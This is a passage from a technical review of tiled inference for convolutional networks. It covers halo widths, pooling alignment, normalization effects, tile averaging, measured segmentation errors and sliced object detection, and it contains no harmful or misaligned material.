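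Later versions usually add zero padding, so that the output is as large as the input. Majurski and Bajcsy (2021), in *Exact Tile-Based Segmentation Inference for Images Larger than GPU Memory*, worked out the procedure for such a version at NIST, the US standards institute:

1. Divide the output image into a grid of output tiles that do not overlap.
2. For each output tile, cut out the same region of the input image, together with a halo on every side where the image continues.
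3. Run the network on this larger input tile.
4. Discard the predictions in the halo.
5. Copy the remaining predictions to their place in the output image.

Every output pixel then comes from exactly one tile. The graphics processor holds one input tile at a time, while the output image is assembled in the computer's main memory.

### How wide the halo must be

Zero padding at the edge of a tile corrupts the predictions near it, because the whole image has real content there. If the halo is at least half as wide as the receptive field, the zeros reach only predictions that the program discards. For networks like U-Net, Majurski and Bajcsy calculate this width as

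$$\text{halo} = \sum_{c=0}^{N-1} 2^{\,l_c} \left\lfloor \frac{k_c}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the sum covers the $N$ convolutions on the longest path through the network and $k_c$ is the kernel width of convolution $c$. The level $l_c$ is the number of pooling layers before that convolution minus the number of enlarging steps. At level $l_c$, one value corresponds to $2^{l_c}$ input pixels.

U-Net has four 3 × 3 convolutions at each level from 0 to 3, two on the way down and two on the way up, and another two at level 4. The halo is therefore

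$$4 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 + 4 \times 4 + 4 \times 8 + 2 \times 16 = 92 \text{ pixels}.$$

This agrees with the original network, whose output is 2 × 92 pixels narrower than its input. Majurski and Bajcsy round the halo up to 96, the next multiple of 16. An output tile 832 pixels wide then needs an input tile 832 + 2 × 96 = 1,024 pixels wide, so the network processes about 51% more pixels than the output tile contains.

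The formula counts only the convolutions, and the pooling windows can add a little to the reach. For a smaller U-Net with two pooling layers, the formula gives 20 pixels. *How to get rid of tiling artifacts*, a tutorial from 2025, calculated which input pixels influence a central output pixel in a network of this design and found a receptive field 44 pixels wide, so the halo has to be 22 pixels wide. Rounding up to a multiple of the network's total stride, 4, would leave the halo at 20 pixels, which is two too few. The same calculation for the full U-Net gives a required halo of 94 pixels when output tiles start on a multiple of 16, so the rounded halo of 96 pixels is wide enough in that case.

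### Where tiles may start

Each value in U-Net's smallest feature map summarises a block of 16 × 16 input pixels, plus some surroundings. A tile that starts 5 pixels further along divides the image into different blocks. For example, a pooling layer that takes the larger value of each pair in the row 5, 1, 4, 2 outputs 5 and 4. If the tile starts one value later, the first pair is 1 and 4, so the first output is 4. No halo can fix this, because the values are grouped differently even when the tile includes all the necessary context.

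In *How Shift Equivariance Impacts Metric Learning for Instance Segmentation*, Rumberger, Yu and colleagues (2021) analysed the effect for U-Nets with $l$ pooling layers that each shrink the map by a factor of $f$. Moving the image by a multiple of $f^l$ pixels moves the output by the same amount, but other shifts can change the output values. In $d$ dimensions, the network can compute up to $f^{dl}$ different functions, depending on where an output pixel lies within its block of side $f^l$. For the standard U-Net, that is up to 256 functions on a grid that repeats every 16 pixels.

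Rumberger and colleagues proved that tiling is equivalent to processing the whole image if the convolutions have no padding and the width of each output tile is a multiple of $f^l$. For the original U-Net, $f^l$ is 16, but the output tiles are 388 pixels wide, which is 4 more than a multiple of 16. Placing these tiles side by side offsets each tile's pooling grid by 4 pixels from its neighbour's. Cropping the outputs to 384 pixels would fix this. Ronneberger and colleagues required only that every pooling layer's input have an even height and width, which stops the layer from dropping a row or column but doesn't align neighbouring tiles.

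To test the rule, Majurski and Bajcsy cut 32 overlapping squares of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels from one image, each shifted one pixel from the last. They compared the outputs in the region all the squares shared, well away from the edges. The outputs were identical only when the offset was a multiple of 16 pixels.

The skip connections also restrict which input tile sizes work. Pooling shrinks an input 500 pixels high to 250, 125, 62 and then 31 rows, dropping the odd row at 125. On the way back up, the maps have 62 and then 124 rows, and the network can't join the 124-row map to the stored 125-row map. Making both the output tile and the halo multiples of 16 avoids this problem and keeps the tiles aligned.

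Many programs break the alignment at the far edge of the image by moving the last tile inwards until it fits. *SWITi* (Carrara, Kukde and colleagues, 2026) describes this for one common scheme. The move is harmless only if its distance is a multiple of the total stride. Majurski and Bajcsy instead use a narrower last tile, whose width is still a multiple of 16.

*Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (Niemitalo, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines seamless tiling more strictly, requiring the result to stay the same when the grid of tiles moves by any whole number of pixels. A network made only of unpadded convolutions with a stride of 1 and operations applied to each value separately can meet this definition. U-Net generally can't, although correctly aligned tiles reproduce its whole-image output.

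### Layers that make exact tiling impossible

Batch normalization allows exact tiling as long as its constants stay frozen after training. With instance normalization, the same pixel gets different values in different tiles. The tutorial demonstrates this with one pixel in four overlapping tiles of an electron microscope image. The pixel's features were identical in all four tiles after the first convolution but differed after the instance normalization layer that followed.

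A wider halo does not help, because instance normalization averages over the halo too. Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, calculated which input pixels can affect the centre of a tile. The U-Net's receptive field was a limited region around the centre when the statistics were fixed, but instance normalization expanded it to the whole tile, whatever its size.

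Squeeze-and-excitation blocks and attention across the whole tile cause the same problem. Majurski and Bajcsy exclude squeeze-and-excitation and self-attention layers from their method. They also exclude deformable convolutions, which have no fixed receptive field because the pixels they sample depend on the image's content.

Chu and colleagues replace averages over the whole map with averages over fixed windows, which would in principle make exact tiling possible again. But every converted layer extends the receptive field by half a window on each side, or 192 input pixels for a 384-pixel window. A network with ten such layers in a row would need a halo of more than 1,900 pixels.

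Steps outside the network can have the same effect as a global operation. Some programs stretch the brightness of each tile to a standard range before running the network, which rescales a dark tile differently from its bright neighbour. To keep tiling exact, the program has to calculate the brightness range once, from the whole image or from the training data.

Random sampling within a network also prevents an exact match. Some restoration networks produce one of several plausible images each time they run, so two neighbouring tiles may show different versions of the same structure. Carrara and colleagues point out that this happens even when both tiles contain the full receptive field.

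### The outer border of the image

At the image's outer border, a tile needs the same padding as the whole image would have. If the network pads its feature maps with zeros, the program should leave out the halo on that side, so that the network adds the same zeros to the tile as it would to the whole image.

Adding a 96-pixel black border around the whole image, so that all tiles have the same size, gives a different result from a single pass over the original image. In the single pass, every layer has zeros just outside the image. With the black border, the first convolution also processes the border pixels and adds its bias, so the second layer may receive nonzero values there. This difference can spread into the image.

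The program also has to pad the image by mirroring before cutting it into tiles. Majurski and Bajcsy mirror the edge of the whole image until its height and width are multiples of 16. Mirroring each tile separately would put reflected content along the seams, where the real image continues.

### Errors from a narrow halo

Majurski and Bajcsy measured the effect of too narrow a halo. They trained a U-Net to separate stem cell colonies from the background in microscope images of about 20,000 × 20,000 pixels. Their graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory and could process at most 3,584 × 3,584 pixels in one pass. They cut out 20 regions of this size and ran the network on each region whole, then again in input tiles of 512 pixels. The table shows the average number of pixel labels that changed, out of 12.8 million per region, and the running time compared with a single pass.

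| Halo | Output tile | Changed labels per image | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 7,773 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 480 | 5,455 | 1.31 |
| 32 | 448 | 2,372 | 1.36 |
| 48 | 416 | 1,194 | 1.61 |
| 64 | 384 | 434 | 1.85 |
| 80 | 352 | 72 | 2.21 |
| 96 | 320 | 0 | 2.58 |

With the full halo, the network's output probabilities still differed by about 0.0000000004, which is rounding error. A U-Net with random weights, run on random noise, also needed a halo of 96 pixels to give identical labels. This is good evidence that exactness follows from the architecture and not from anything the network has learned about cells.

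Without a halo, 0.06% of the labels changed, and these errors came from the edges of the tiles. The 512-pixel grid has 12 seams, each 3,584 pixels long, so there was about one wrong label for every 5.5 pixels of seam. A program that counts or outlines cells could split a colony along a seam even though the overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Using a smaller halo

Deeper networks need much wider halos. Majurski and Bajcsy list halos of 192 pixels for the segmentation network SegNet, 384 for FC-DenseNet-56 and 1,120 for FC-DenseNet-103, which are also segmentation networks. With a halo of 1,120 pixels, a square input tile 2,304 pixels wide would leave an output tile only 64 pixels wide, and the network would process 1,296 times as many pixels as it kept.

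Using the effective receptive field to set the halo width can reduce computation. Majurski and Bajcsy measured this field for their U-Net and estimated a halo of 96 pixels, which is no smaller than the architecture requires. For FC-DenseNet-56 they estimated 160 pixels, less than half the width that the architecture requires.

They then ran FC-DenseNet-56 on regions of 2,304 × 2,304 pixels with input tiles of 1,152. With a halo of 160 pixels, an average of 0.2 pixel labels per image changed, or about four across all 20 images. At 192 pixels, none did. The probabilities kept getting closer to the whole-image values until the halo reached about 256 pixels, but by amounts far too small to change a label. Compared with a single pass, tiling took 2.32 times as long with a halo of 192 pixels and 5.89 times as long with the full 384.

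Experiments by Niemitalo and colleagues on enlarging satellite images also suggest that the outermost pixels matter most. They trained networks whose outputs left out progressively wider borders of the input. With zero padding, leaving out a border one input pixel wide reduced the mean squared error by 2.4%, and leaving out five pixels reduced it by only 2.7%, although the padding could influence outputs up to ten pixels from the edge.

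A halo based on the effective receptive field has a weaker guarantee than one based on the architecture, which works for every image and every set of weights. The smaller halo works for images like those in the test, and retraining the network could make it too small. Majurski and Bajcsy call the estimate "not foolproof".

### Averaging overlapping tiles

Many widely used programs don't aim for an exact result. They let the tiles overlap and average the predictions, which turns an abrupt change at the seam into a gradual one. If $p_t(i)$ is the prediction of tile $t$ at position $i$ and $w_t(i)$ is its weight, the output is

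$$p(i) = \frac{\sum_t w_t(i)\, p_t(i)}{\sum_t w_t(i)}.$$

The weights are usually highest at the centre of a tile, because predictions near its edge lack context. nnU-Net, a program that configures itself for medical segmentation tasks, and Cellpose, which outlines cells in microscope images, both work this way. In *nnU-Net* (2018), neighbouring tiles overlap by half their width, so a voxel (the equivalent of a pixel in a three-dimensional scan) can lie in eight tiles. The program also runs eight mirrored versions of each tile, so a central voxel's label can depend on 64 predictions.

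*BS* (2026), which describes a system for marking lesions in PET/CT scans, specifies the full tiling procedure. The tiles are 192 voxels wide and start 96 voxels apart. The weights on the predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 voxels and never drop below 0.001. The program keeps running totals of the weighted predictions and of the weights, then divides the first by the second at the end.

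Along one axis, a voxel 24 voxels from the centre of one tile is 72 from the centre of the next, and the nearer tile has 98% of the weight. At a voxel halfway between the centres, each tile has 50%. If one tile gives that halfway voxel a lesion probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.3, the combined probability is 0.6, even if a single pass over the whole scan would have given a different value.

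A Hann window, borrowed from signal processing, blends more gradually. For a tile of width $T$, the weight at distance $x$ from its edge is

$$w(x) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi x}{T}\right).$$

When tiles start half a width apart, the two weights at any point are $\sin^2$ and $\cos^2$ of the same angle. They add up to 1, so no division is needed except near the image border, where the second tile is missing. At 24 voxels from the centre of a 192-voxel tile, the nearer tile has 85% of the weight instead of 98%.

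Both kinds of weights include predictions that exact tiling would discard, so they can add errors even when the network is purely local and exact tiling is possible. Setting the weights to zero throughout the halo removes these errors. If the network also meets the other conditions, the overlapping predictions agree and the remaining weights do not affect the result.

The exact shape of the weights may not matter much. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) reports that bell-shaped weights falling from 1 to 0.1 were only slightly better than equal ones. Carrara and colleagues warn that averaging is riskier in image restoration because it can blur fine detail. If two tiles place the same thin filament one pixel apart, averaging them makes the filament wider and fainter.

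Averaging can also take more computation than exact tiling. With tiles overlapping by half, the network processes a typical pixel four times in two dimensions and eight times in three. Exact tiling processes each pixel an average of 1.5 times for a U-Net with 1,024-pixel tiles. For the smaller three-dimensional U-Net, the average is 2.4 times per voxel, with tiles 192 voxels wide and the 22-voxel halo rounded up to 24. Larger overlaps are slower still. *Beyond Segmentation* (2026) used a convolutional network to locate the openings of the coronary arteries in heart scans. Increasing the overlap from 25% to 75% raised the time per patient from 31 to 93 seconds without a consistent gain in accuracy.

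### Errors that exact tiling preserves

Exact tiling reproduces the whole-image output, including its mistakes. Splitting the feature computation of Alsallakh and colleagues' traffic light detector into exact tiles would not remove its blind band, because the zero padding at the top of the frame would have the same effect as before.

Rumberger and colleagues found a similar fault in networks that assign similar output values to pixels in the same cell and different values to pixels in different cells. When they trained such a U-Net on output windows of 16 × 16 pixels, the last pixel of one block never appeared next to the first pixel of the following block. Training therefore did nothing to make their output values consistent, and the network could split a cell at a block boundary even when it processed the whole image in one pass. Exact tiling would reproduce these splits. Training on larger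 output windows removed the splits.

Exact tiling can also require input tiles much larger than the training crops, and Ashesh and colleagues' image-splitting networks made worse predictions on enlarged tiles. The whole-image output is a poor target for such a network. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), a later paper on nnU-Net, advises against processing the whole scan in one pass because of zero padding and instance normalization. nnU-Net instead keeps its tiles at the training size, even though their predictions will not match exactly.

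## Measured errors of tiled and whole-image inference

Exact tiling gives the same output as a single pass, so the two can differ in accuracy only when tiling is inexact. Researchers who compared both outputs with human-drawn labels or sharp reference images disagree about which is better, partly because some also changed how they trained the network.

### Brain scans, rooftops and steel

In an early comparison, Reina, Panchumarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Image Tiling Adverse Effects on Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation*, used a U-Net to outline brain tumours in magnetic resonance scans of 335 patients. They split each scan into slices of 240 × 240 pixels and trained the network on random crops of 128 × 128. They scored it with the Dice coefficient,

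$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of tumour pixels the network found, $FP$ the number of healthy pixels it labelled as tumour and $FN$ the number of tumour pixels it missed. A perfect outline scores 1.

They then ran the trained network on whole slices and on five tiles per slice, one in each corner and one in the centre. Where tiles overlapped, they combined the predictions in two ways.

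| Inference | Dice |
|---|---|
| Whole slice | 0.874 |
| Five tiles, averaged and then rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.860 |
| Five tiles, rounded to 0 or 1 and then averaged | 0.900 |

Reina and colleagues conclude that developers should use tiles only when memory limits require it, yet their best score on these slices came from tiles. Switching the order in which they averaged and rounded the tiles' predictions changed the score by 0.040, nearly three times the gap between whole slices and averaged tiles. Suppose one tile gives a pixel a 0.9 probability of being tumour and another gives it 0.3. Averaging first gives 0.6, which rounds to 1, or "tumour". Rounding first gives 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, and Reina and colleagues don't explain how they scored such ties.

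These tiles could not have reproduced the whole-slice output. Like the original U-Net, the network needs a halo of about 92 pixels, and no point in a 128-pixel tile is that far from all four edges. Exact agreement was possible only in the outer corners of the slice, where the tile's edge is also the image's edge. These corners are about 36 × 36 pixels each, together 9% of the slice, and in a brain scan they are mostly empty space. The centre tile also started at pixel 56, which is not a multiple of the total stride of 16. The comparison therefore measures only the error caused by careless tiling.

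Reina and colleagues also noticed that shifting the input by two pixels changed the outline of a tumour. They took this as a sign that pooling could not fully explain the changes, because each pooling layer has a stride of 2. But the layers' combined stride is 16, so a two-pixel shift can change the output.

Their 3D U-Net, trained on cubes 128 voxels wide, scored 0.897 on whole scans and 0.898 or 0.899 with nine tiles, and the difference was not significant. They suggest that the third dimension supplied enough context. The network also contains instance normalization, a global operation, and a whole scan has more than four times as many voxels as a training cube. A global operation therefore does not always lower the average score on larger inputs. Scores for individual scans, which had a standard deviation of 0.07, could still differ between the two methods.

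One experiment used satellite images of Las Vegas, with a separate network trained for each tile size. The Dice score rose from 0.873 with 128-pixel tiles to 0.918 with whole images resized to 640 pixels. (The paper's text gives 0.791 for the smallest tiles, but its table gives 0.873.) A score based on correctly outlined buildings rose from 0.748 to 0.847. With small tiles, the networks merged the houses around a cul-de-sac, an error that hardly affects a pixel-based score but counts as several missed buildings. Because the training crops grew along with the test tiles, the experiment can't show which change caused the improvement.

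In *A deep learning approach for complex microstructure inference* (2021), Durmaz, Müller and colleagues trained U-Nets on tiles of several sizes to mark one kind of crystal structure in microscope images of steel. They tested each network on tiles of its training size and on whole images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They scored the results by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area that either covers.

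The networks always scored higher on whole images than on tiles, by up to 6 points for those trained on small tiles. The weights were the same in both tests, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. Durmaz and colleagues attribute it to the edges of the tiles. Training on tiles only 64 pixels wide lowered the score by less than 2 points when the networks were tested on whole images, so in this task small tiles lowered scores far more at test time than in training.

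Zero padding probably accounts for much of the edge effect. In *Tiling and stitching segmentation output for remote sensing* (2018), Huang, Reichman and colleagues ran a U-Net on aerial photographs with and without padding. Padding raised the error rate near tile edges by as much as 35%. Without padding, the error rate was fairly uniform. They expect discarding edge predictions to work better than averaging them with the next tile's. *A Generalized Deep Learning Framework for Whole-Slide Image Segmentation and Analysis* (2020) also reports better results on tissue slides from using 1,024-pixel tiles after training on 256-pixel ones, but it describes only how the output looked.

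### Mismatches that remain with a full halo

To find out what remains once edge effects are gone, Buglakova and colleagues gave every tile a sufficient halo, discarded the halo's predictions and did no averaging. They used three sets of microscope volumes:

- *organoids*, a single electron microscope volume of tissue grown from colorectal cancer, measuring about 1,350 × 1,506 × 1,647 voxels
- *plants*, five volumes showing cell nuclei in the ovules of *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant
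- *embryo*, 35 volumes showing cell nuclei in mouse embryos.

The network was a 3D U-Net with two downsampling steps. It was trained on tiles 192 voxels wide and run on tiles 128 voxels wide, and only the normalization was varied.

Their measure of seams, tile mismatch, compares the predictions of two overlapping tiles in the region where both have full context. If $O_{i1}$ and $O_{i2}$ are these predictions for pair $i$ of $M$ pairs, it is

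$$\text{tile mismatch} = \operatorname*{median}_{i=1,\dots,M} \big(1 - \mathrm{Dice}(O_{i1}, O_{i2})\big).$$

Buglakova and colleagues also recorded the largest difference at any voxel, $\max_i |O_{i1} - O_{i2}|$, because a median can be zero even if nearly half the pairs disagree. They reported "no" mismatch only when this maximum was zero. The paired tiles started 96 voxels apart, a multiple of the total stride of 4, so misaligned pooling can't have caused the differences.

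A second measure compares two modes of the same network on the same image. For batch normalization, training mode means batch statistics and evaluation mode means the stored constants. With $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{eval}}$ as the two predictions, the measure is

$$\text{train/eval disparity} = 1 - \mathrm{Dice}(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{eval}}).$$

The table shows the results in evaluation mode. The mismatch and disparity values are for the boundaries of cells or nuclei. The next part explains batch renormalization, a variant of batch normalization.

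| | Batch normalization | Instance normalization | Batch renormalization | No normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile mismatch, organoids | no | 0.11 | no | no |
| Tile mismatch, plants | no | 0.05 | no | no |
| Tile mismatch, embryo | no | 0.16 | no | no |
| Train/eval disparity, organoids | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dice, organoid boundaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Dice, organoid matrix | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
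| Dice, plant boundaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Dice, embryo boundaries | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Instance normalization left a mismatch in all three datasets. Rescaling each tile's brightness before it entered a network with batch normalization left smaller mismatches, between 0.01 and 0.09.

The stitched predictions also contained false structures in empty regions. Instance normalization is a likely cause, because it divides each channel by its standard deviation within the tile. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 0.2 in a tile full of cells and 0.01 in an empty one. A noise fluctuation of 0.03 is then 0.15 standard deviations in the full tile but 3 in the empty one. Later layers may respond to the larger value as they would to a real boundary. Blending the seams would not remove a false structure in the middle of a tile.

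With instance normalization, mismatches grew on unfamiliar data. When Buglakova and colleagues applied a network trained on mouse embryos to the plant images, the mismatch was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a network trained on plants. On the embryo images, the mismatch was 0.18 for a network trained on plants and 0.16 for one trained on embryos. Batch renormalization again left no mismatch, but its boundary score on the plant images fell from 0.74 to 0.29 when the network was trained on embryos instead of plants, about as low as the 0.27 with instance normalization. An output can therefore be badly wrong without the visible seams that might have warned the user.

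### Constants gathered from single tiles

Batch normalization allowed seamless tiling, but the network's Dice score for organoid boundaries fell from 0.75 in training mode to 0.49 in evaluation mode. Buglakova and colleagues trained with one tile per batch, so in training mode the layer normalized each tile by its own statistics, as instance normalization does. Evaluation mode replaces these statistics with a running average over many tiles, which may not match the statistics of any one tile.

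*Is BatchNorm a good choice for my problem?*, a tutorial that accompanies the paper, shows how much the tiles vary. Boundaries take up 9% of the organoid volume, but most of its 1,716 tiles contain none. The author estimates that a batch would need at least 32 tiles for its share of boundary to stay reasonably close to 9%, while training batches for such volumes usually hold two or three. The author then ran the first convolution on 100 random training tiles and found that the stored means were wrong for most of them.

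The gap between tiled and whole-image inference also appears on the training images, so collecting more labelled data does not close it. A developer could easily mistake it for overfitting, where a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. Running the same images in both modes is a quick way to check for the gap.

Evaluation mode improved the score for the extracellular matrix, the material between the cells, from 0.61 to 0.82. This material can fill an entire tile. If it gives a channel high values throughout the tile, subtracting the tile's mean removes the evidence that those values are unusually high, whereas subtracting a stored mean preserves it. Consistent with this, instance-normalized networks worked best when tiles were large enough to resemble the whole image. The inference tiles had only 30% as many voxels as the training tiles, which may also have lowered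 the matrix score.

Batch renormalization, which Sergey Ioffe proposed in 2017, moves the network from batch statistics to stored constants while training is still under way. If $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored values, the layer computes

$$y = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}\, r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_B - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

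Substituting $r$ and $d$ gives $y = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, the formula the layer uses after training. Using stored constants from the start of training can make the weights grow out of control. Buglakova and colleagues therefore used ordinary batch normalization, with $r$ fixed at 1 and $d$ at 0, for the first 1,000 training steps, or 5,000 for plants. Over the next 1,000 steps they gradually relaxed the limits, until $r$ could vary between 1/3 and 3 and $d$ between −5 and 5.

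Batch renormalization gave a boundary score of 0.73 on organoids, with no mismatch between tiles. Leaving out normalization worked almost as well on organoids but failed on plants. However, batch renormalization requires developers to retrain the network and choose when to introduce it. The evidence is narrow, because the organoid test region comes from the same volume as the training region and the plant score comes from a single test volume.

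### Seams in generative models

Fixed constants cannot make tiles match when the network draws random samples. Carrara and colleagues studied MicroSplit, a generative model that separates overlapping structures in fluorescence images. Averaging 64 samples per tile reduces the mismatch between neighbouring tiles, but any remaining mismatch stays at the same seam.

Random sampling accounted for a small part of the seams in PaviaATN, a dataset of cells with two labelled proteins, actin and tubulin. Increasing the number of samples per tile from 1 to 256 reduced the measured severity of the seams by about 7.5%. Carrara and colleagues attribute the rest to tiles smaller than the model's receptive field.

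The SWITi method moves the tile between samples. With 64 samples in two dimensions, the tile takes eight positions along each axis, so each pixel falls in the central part of 64 differently placed tiles. Crossing the edge of a central part replaces eight of the 64 predictions, so a step of 0.8 between neighbouring tiles shrinks to about 0.1. The method needs almost no extra computation, because the model would have drawn 64 samples anyway. For a network that gives only one answer per tile, it amounts to ordinary averaging of overlapping tiles and takes longer.

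Tile mismatch can't measure the improvement in a finished image, because it needs the separate predictions of overlapping tiles. Carrara and colleagues devised a test that needs only the stitched output and the positions of the seams. For each tile, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the differences between adjacent pixels on opposite sides of the seams.
2. Calculate the same kind of differences in narrow strips on both sides of the seams.
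3. Measure how much the two sets differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
4. Randomly reassign the values to the two sets 1,000 times, in blocks of three neighbours, and repeat the measurement each time.
5. Divide one plus the number of random assignments with at least as large a divergence by 1,001.

The test gives a p-value, and a value below 0.05 counts as a detected seam. It reassigns differences in blocks because neighbouring differences tend to be similar, and reassigning them one by one would cause too many false detections. The fraction of rejected tests, which is the share of tiles with a detected seam, should be about 0.05 in an image without seams. It was 0.057 and 0.058 on the true images of the two PaviaATN proteins, and ranged from 0.067 to 0.098 on the other datasets.

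With SWITi, the fraction of rejected tests fell from 0.965 to 0.497 on one PaviaATN channel and from 0.993 to 0.771 on the other, so about half the tiles in the first and three quarters in the second still had a detectable seam. The fraction fell in all eight channels across three datasets, but in one channel the severity score rose from 5.27 to 5.79. Most detections in that channel were in the background, where even a faint step stands out.

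Carrara and colleagues tested for seams only at their original positions, so a lower score could mean that the seams had moved. They also compared the predictions with the true images to find the finest detail on which the two agreed. This limit improved in every channel, slightly in some and clearly in others, which supports the view that the seams were actually reduced. Average PSNR on PaviaATN rose only from 21.82 to 21.89 dB because seams cover few pixels, but a biologist could still mistake a seam for the edge of a cell.

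A blurred image can pass the seam test because it has no sharp steps anywhere. *MambaSplit* (2026) compared several networks on the same task. A U-Net and µSplit got many of the best seam scores, although both reconstructed the images considerably less accurately than the paper's own network.

### Why the studies disagree

One proposed explanation is that tiles do better than whole images when a network has global operations. Another is that they do so when its receptive field is much wider than the training crop. The table compares the segmentation results with the deblurring and image-splitting results from earlier sections. Scores are comparable only within a row.

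| Network and task | Relevant feature | Training crop | Whole or enlarged input | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D U-Net, brain slices | no global operation described | 128 | Dice 0.874 | Dice 0.860 or 0.900 |
| 3D U-Net, brain scans | instance normalization | 128 | Dice 0.897 | Dice 0.898 or 0.899 |
| U-Net, steel | batch normalization | several sizes | up to 6 points higher | lower |
| MPRNet, deblurring | squeeze-and-excitation | 256 | 32.66 dB | 33.15 dB |
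| Autoencoder, image splitting | receptive field of about 500 pixels | 64 | 30.2 dB | 31.8 dB |

The evidence for global operations is stronger because researchers changed the operations directly. Chu and colleagues replaced MPRNet's whole-frame averages with local ones without changing the weights, and whole-frame inference then scored 33.31 dB, overtaking tiled inference. Buglakova and colleagues removed the mismatch between tiles by changing the normalization, but they had to retrain the network.

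But a global operation doesn't always do noticeable harm, as the results on 3D brain scans show. Buglakova and colleagues also tested UNETR, a segmentation network that is half transformer, whose attention layers could in principle cause visible seams. With fixed normalization constants in its convolutional half, the mismatch rounded to 0.00 in all three datasets, so the attention layers' effect was tiny. With instance normalization, the mismatch was between 0.04 and 0.10.

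The best region for computing a statistic also depends on the task. MPRNet benefits from local averages, but the organoid matrix requires statistics from a region larger than a tile, so tiling does not suit every network with global operations.

The evidence for the receptive field explanation comes mainly from the image-splitting experiments, and the U-Net results don't fit a simple version of it. The brain-slice U-Net has a receptive field at least 185 pixels wide, so a 128-pixel crop fills less than half of its area, yet whole slices scored higher than averaged tiles. If the steel network has the same depth, a 64-pixel tile fills 12% of its receptive field, and whole images still did better. In the image-splitting network, a training patch filled 1.6% of the receptive field. Whole-image inference may do harm only when the percentage is that small, or the harm may depend on how strongly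 the outer pixels influence the output.

Object size can also determine whether tiled or whole-image inference works better. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026) tested detectors of circuit board defects. A detector trained on whole boards shrunk to 640 pixels did well on whole boards but almost completely failed on tiles, with a score as low as 0.014 out of 1. A detector trained on tiles showed the opposite pattern. Shrinking a board also shrinks its defects, so each detector failed on defects of an unfamiliar size. This explains the result without involving global operations or receptive fields.

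None of these studies separated these causes. Doing so would require training the same network with and without a global operation and at several receptive field sizes, then testing every version on both whole images and tiles, with objects kept at the same size in pixels.

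## Tiled object detection

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. When a seam between tiles runs through a car, a segmentation network may mislabel a few pixels near the seam, but a detector may miss the car, report it twice or draw a box around half of it. A program could avoid this by joining the tiles' feature maps before computing any boxes, if the network allows exact tiling. Most programs instead run the complete detector on each tile and then merge the lists of boxes.

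### From slices to one list of boxes

The best-known procedure is Slicing Aided Hyper Inference, or SAHI, from Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel (2022), in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection*. It has six steps:

1. Cut the image into overlapping tiles, called slices.
2. Resize each slice for the detector, keeping its proportions.
3. Run the detector on each slice separately.
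4. Optionally, run it on the whole image too, to find large objects.
5. Convert all boxes to the coordinates of the original image.
6. Merge boxes that seem to show the same object.

Ultralytics, which publishes software for the widely used YOLO detectors, now directs users to its own built-in tiling option instead of its SAHI guide.

The second step magnifies objects relative to a whole-frame pass. If a frame is 1920 pixels wide and the detector's input is 640, the whole-frame pass shrinks every object to a third of its width, while a 640-pixel slice keeps it at full size. Running the whole frame at an input size of 1920 would also keep objects at full size, without seams between slices.

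A 1920 × 1080 camera with an ordinary lens has a focal length of about 1,440 pixels, by the formula of Touvron and colleagues. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide is 41 pixels tall and 12 wide at 60 metres. The square root of the pedestrian's area in the image, a common measure of object size, is 22 pixels in the slice and 7 in the shrunken frame.

*When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of objects a YOLO detector found reached its 25%, 50% and 75% points at object sizes of 5.6, 8.7 and 14.3 input pixels. The figures come from drone images and are only a rough guide for a car, but they suggest that the detector would probably miss the pedestrian in the shrunken frame and find them in the slice. The curve was the same at every input resolution tested, so slicing and a larger input help small objects in the same way.

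### How much the slices must overlap

If slices of width $T$ overlap by $o$ pixels, they start $T - o$ pixels apart. Consider an object that begins just to the left of where a slice starts. That slice cuts it, so it has to fit in the previous slice, which extends only $o$ pixels further. An object of width $w$ is therefore certain to lie whole in some slice only if

$$w \le o.$$

With 640-pixel slices and an overlap of 20%, or 128 pixels, the first three slices in a 1920-pixel-wide frame start at 0, 512 and 1024. A fourth would start at 1536 and run past the edge, so the program moves it back to 1280. Only objects up to 128 pixels wide are certain to fit entirely within at least one slice. Spacing the four slices evenly would raise this limit to 213 pixels without more computation.

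The last column of the table gives the distance beyond which a 4.5-metre-long car crossing in front of the example camera is certain to fit.

| Smallest overlap | Slices across the frame | Widest object certain to fit | Crossing car certain to fit beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none | – |
| 128 | 4 | 128 pixels | 51 m |
| 213 (even spacing) | 4 | 213 pixels | 30 m |
| 320 | 5 | 320 pixels | 20 m |

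The same rule applies to height. Two rows of slices cover 1,080 pixels and overlap by 200. With four slices in each row, the detector runs nine times per frame, once on each of the eight slices and once on the whole frame.

Objects wider than the overlap but narrower than a slice fit only in some positions. On a long regular grid, the share of positions is

$$\frac{T - w}{T - o},$$

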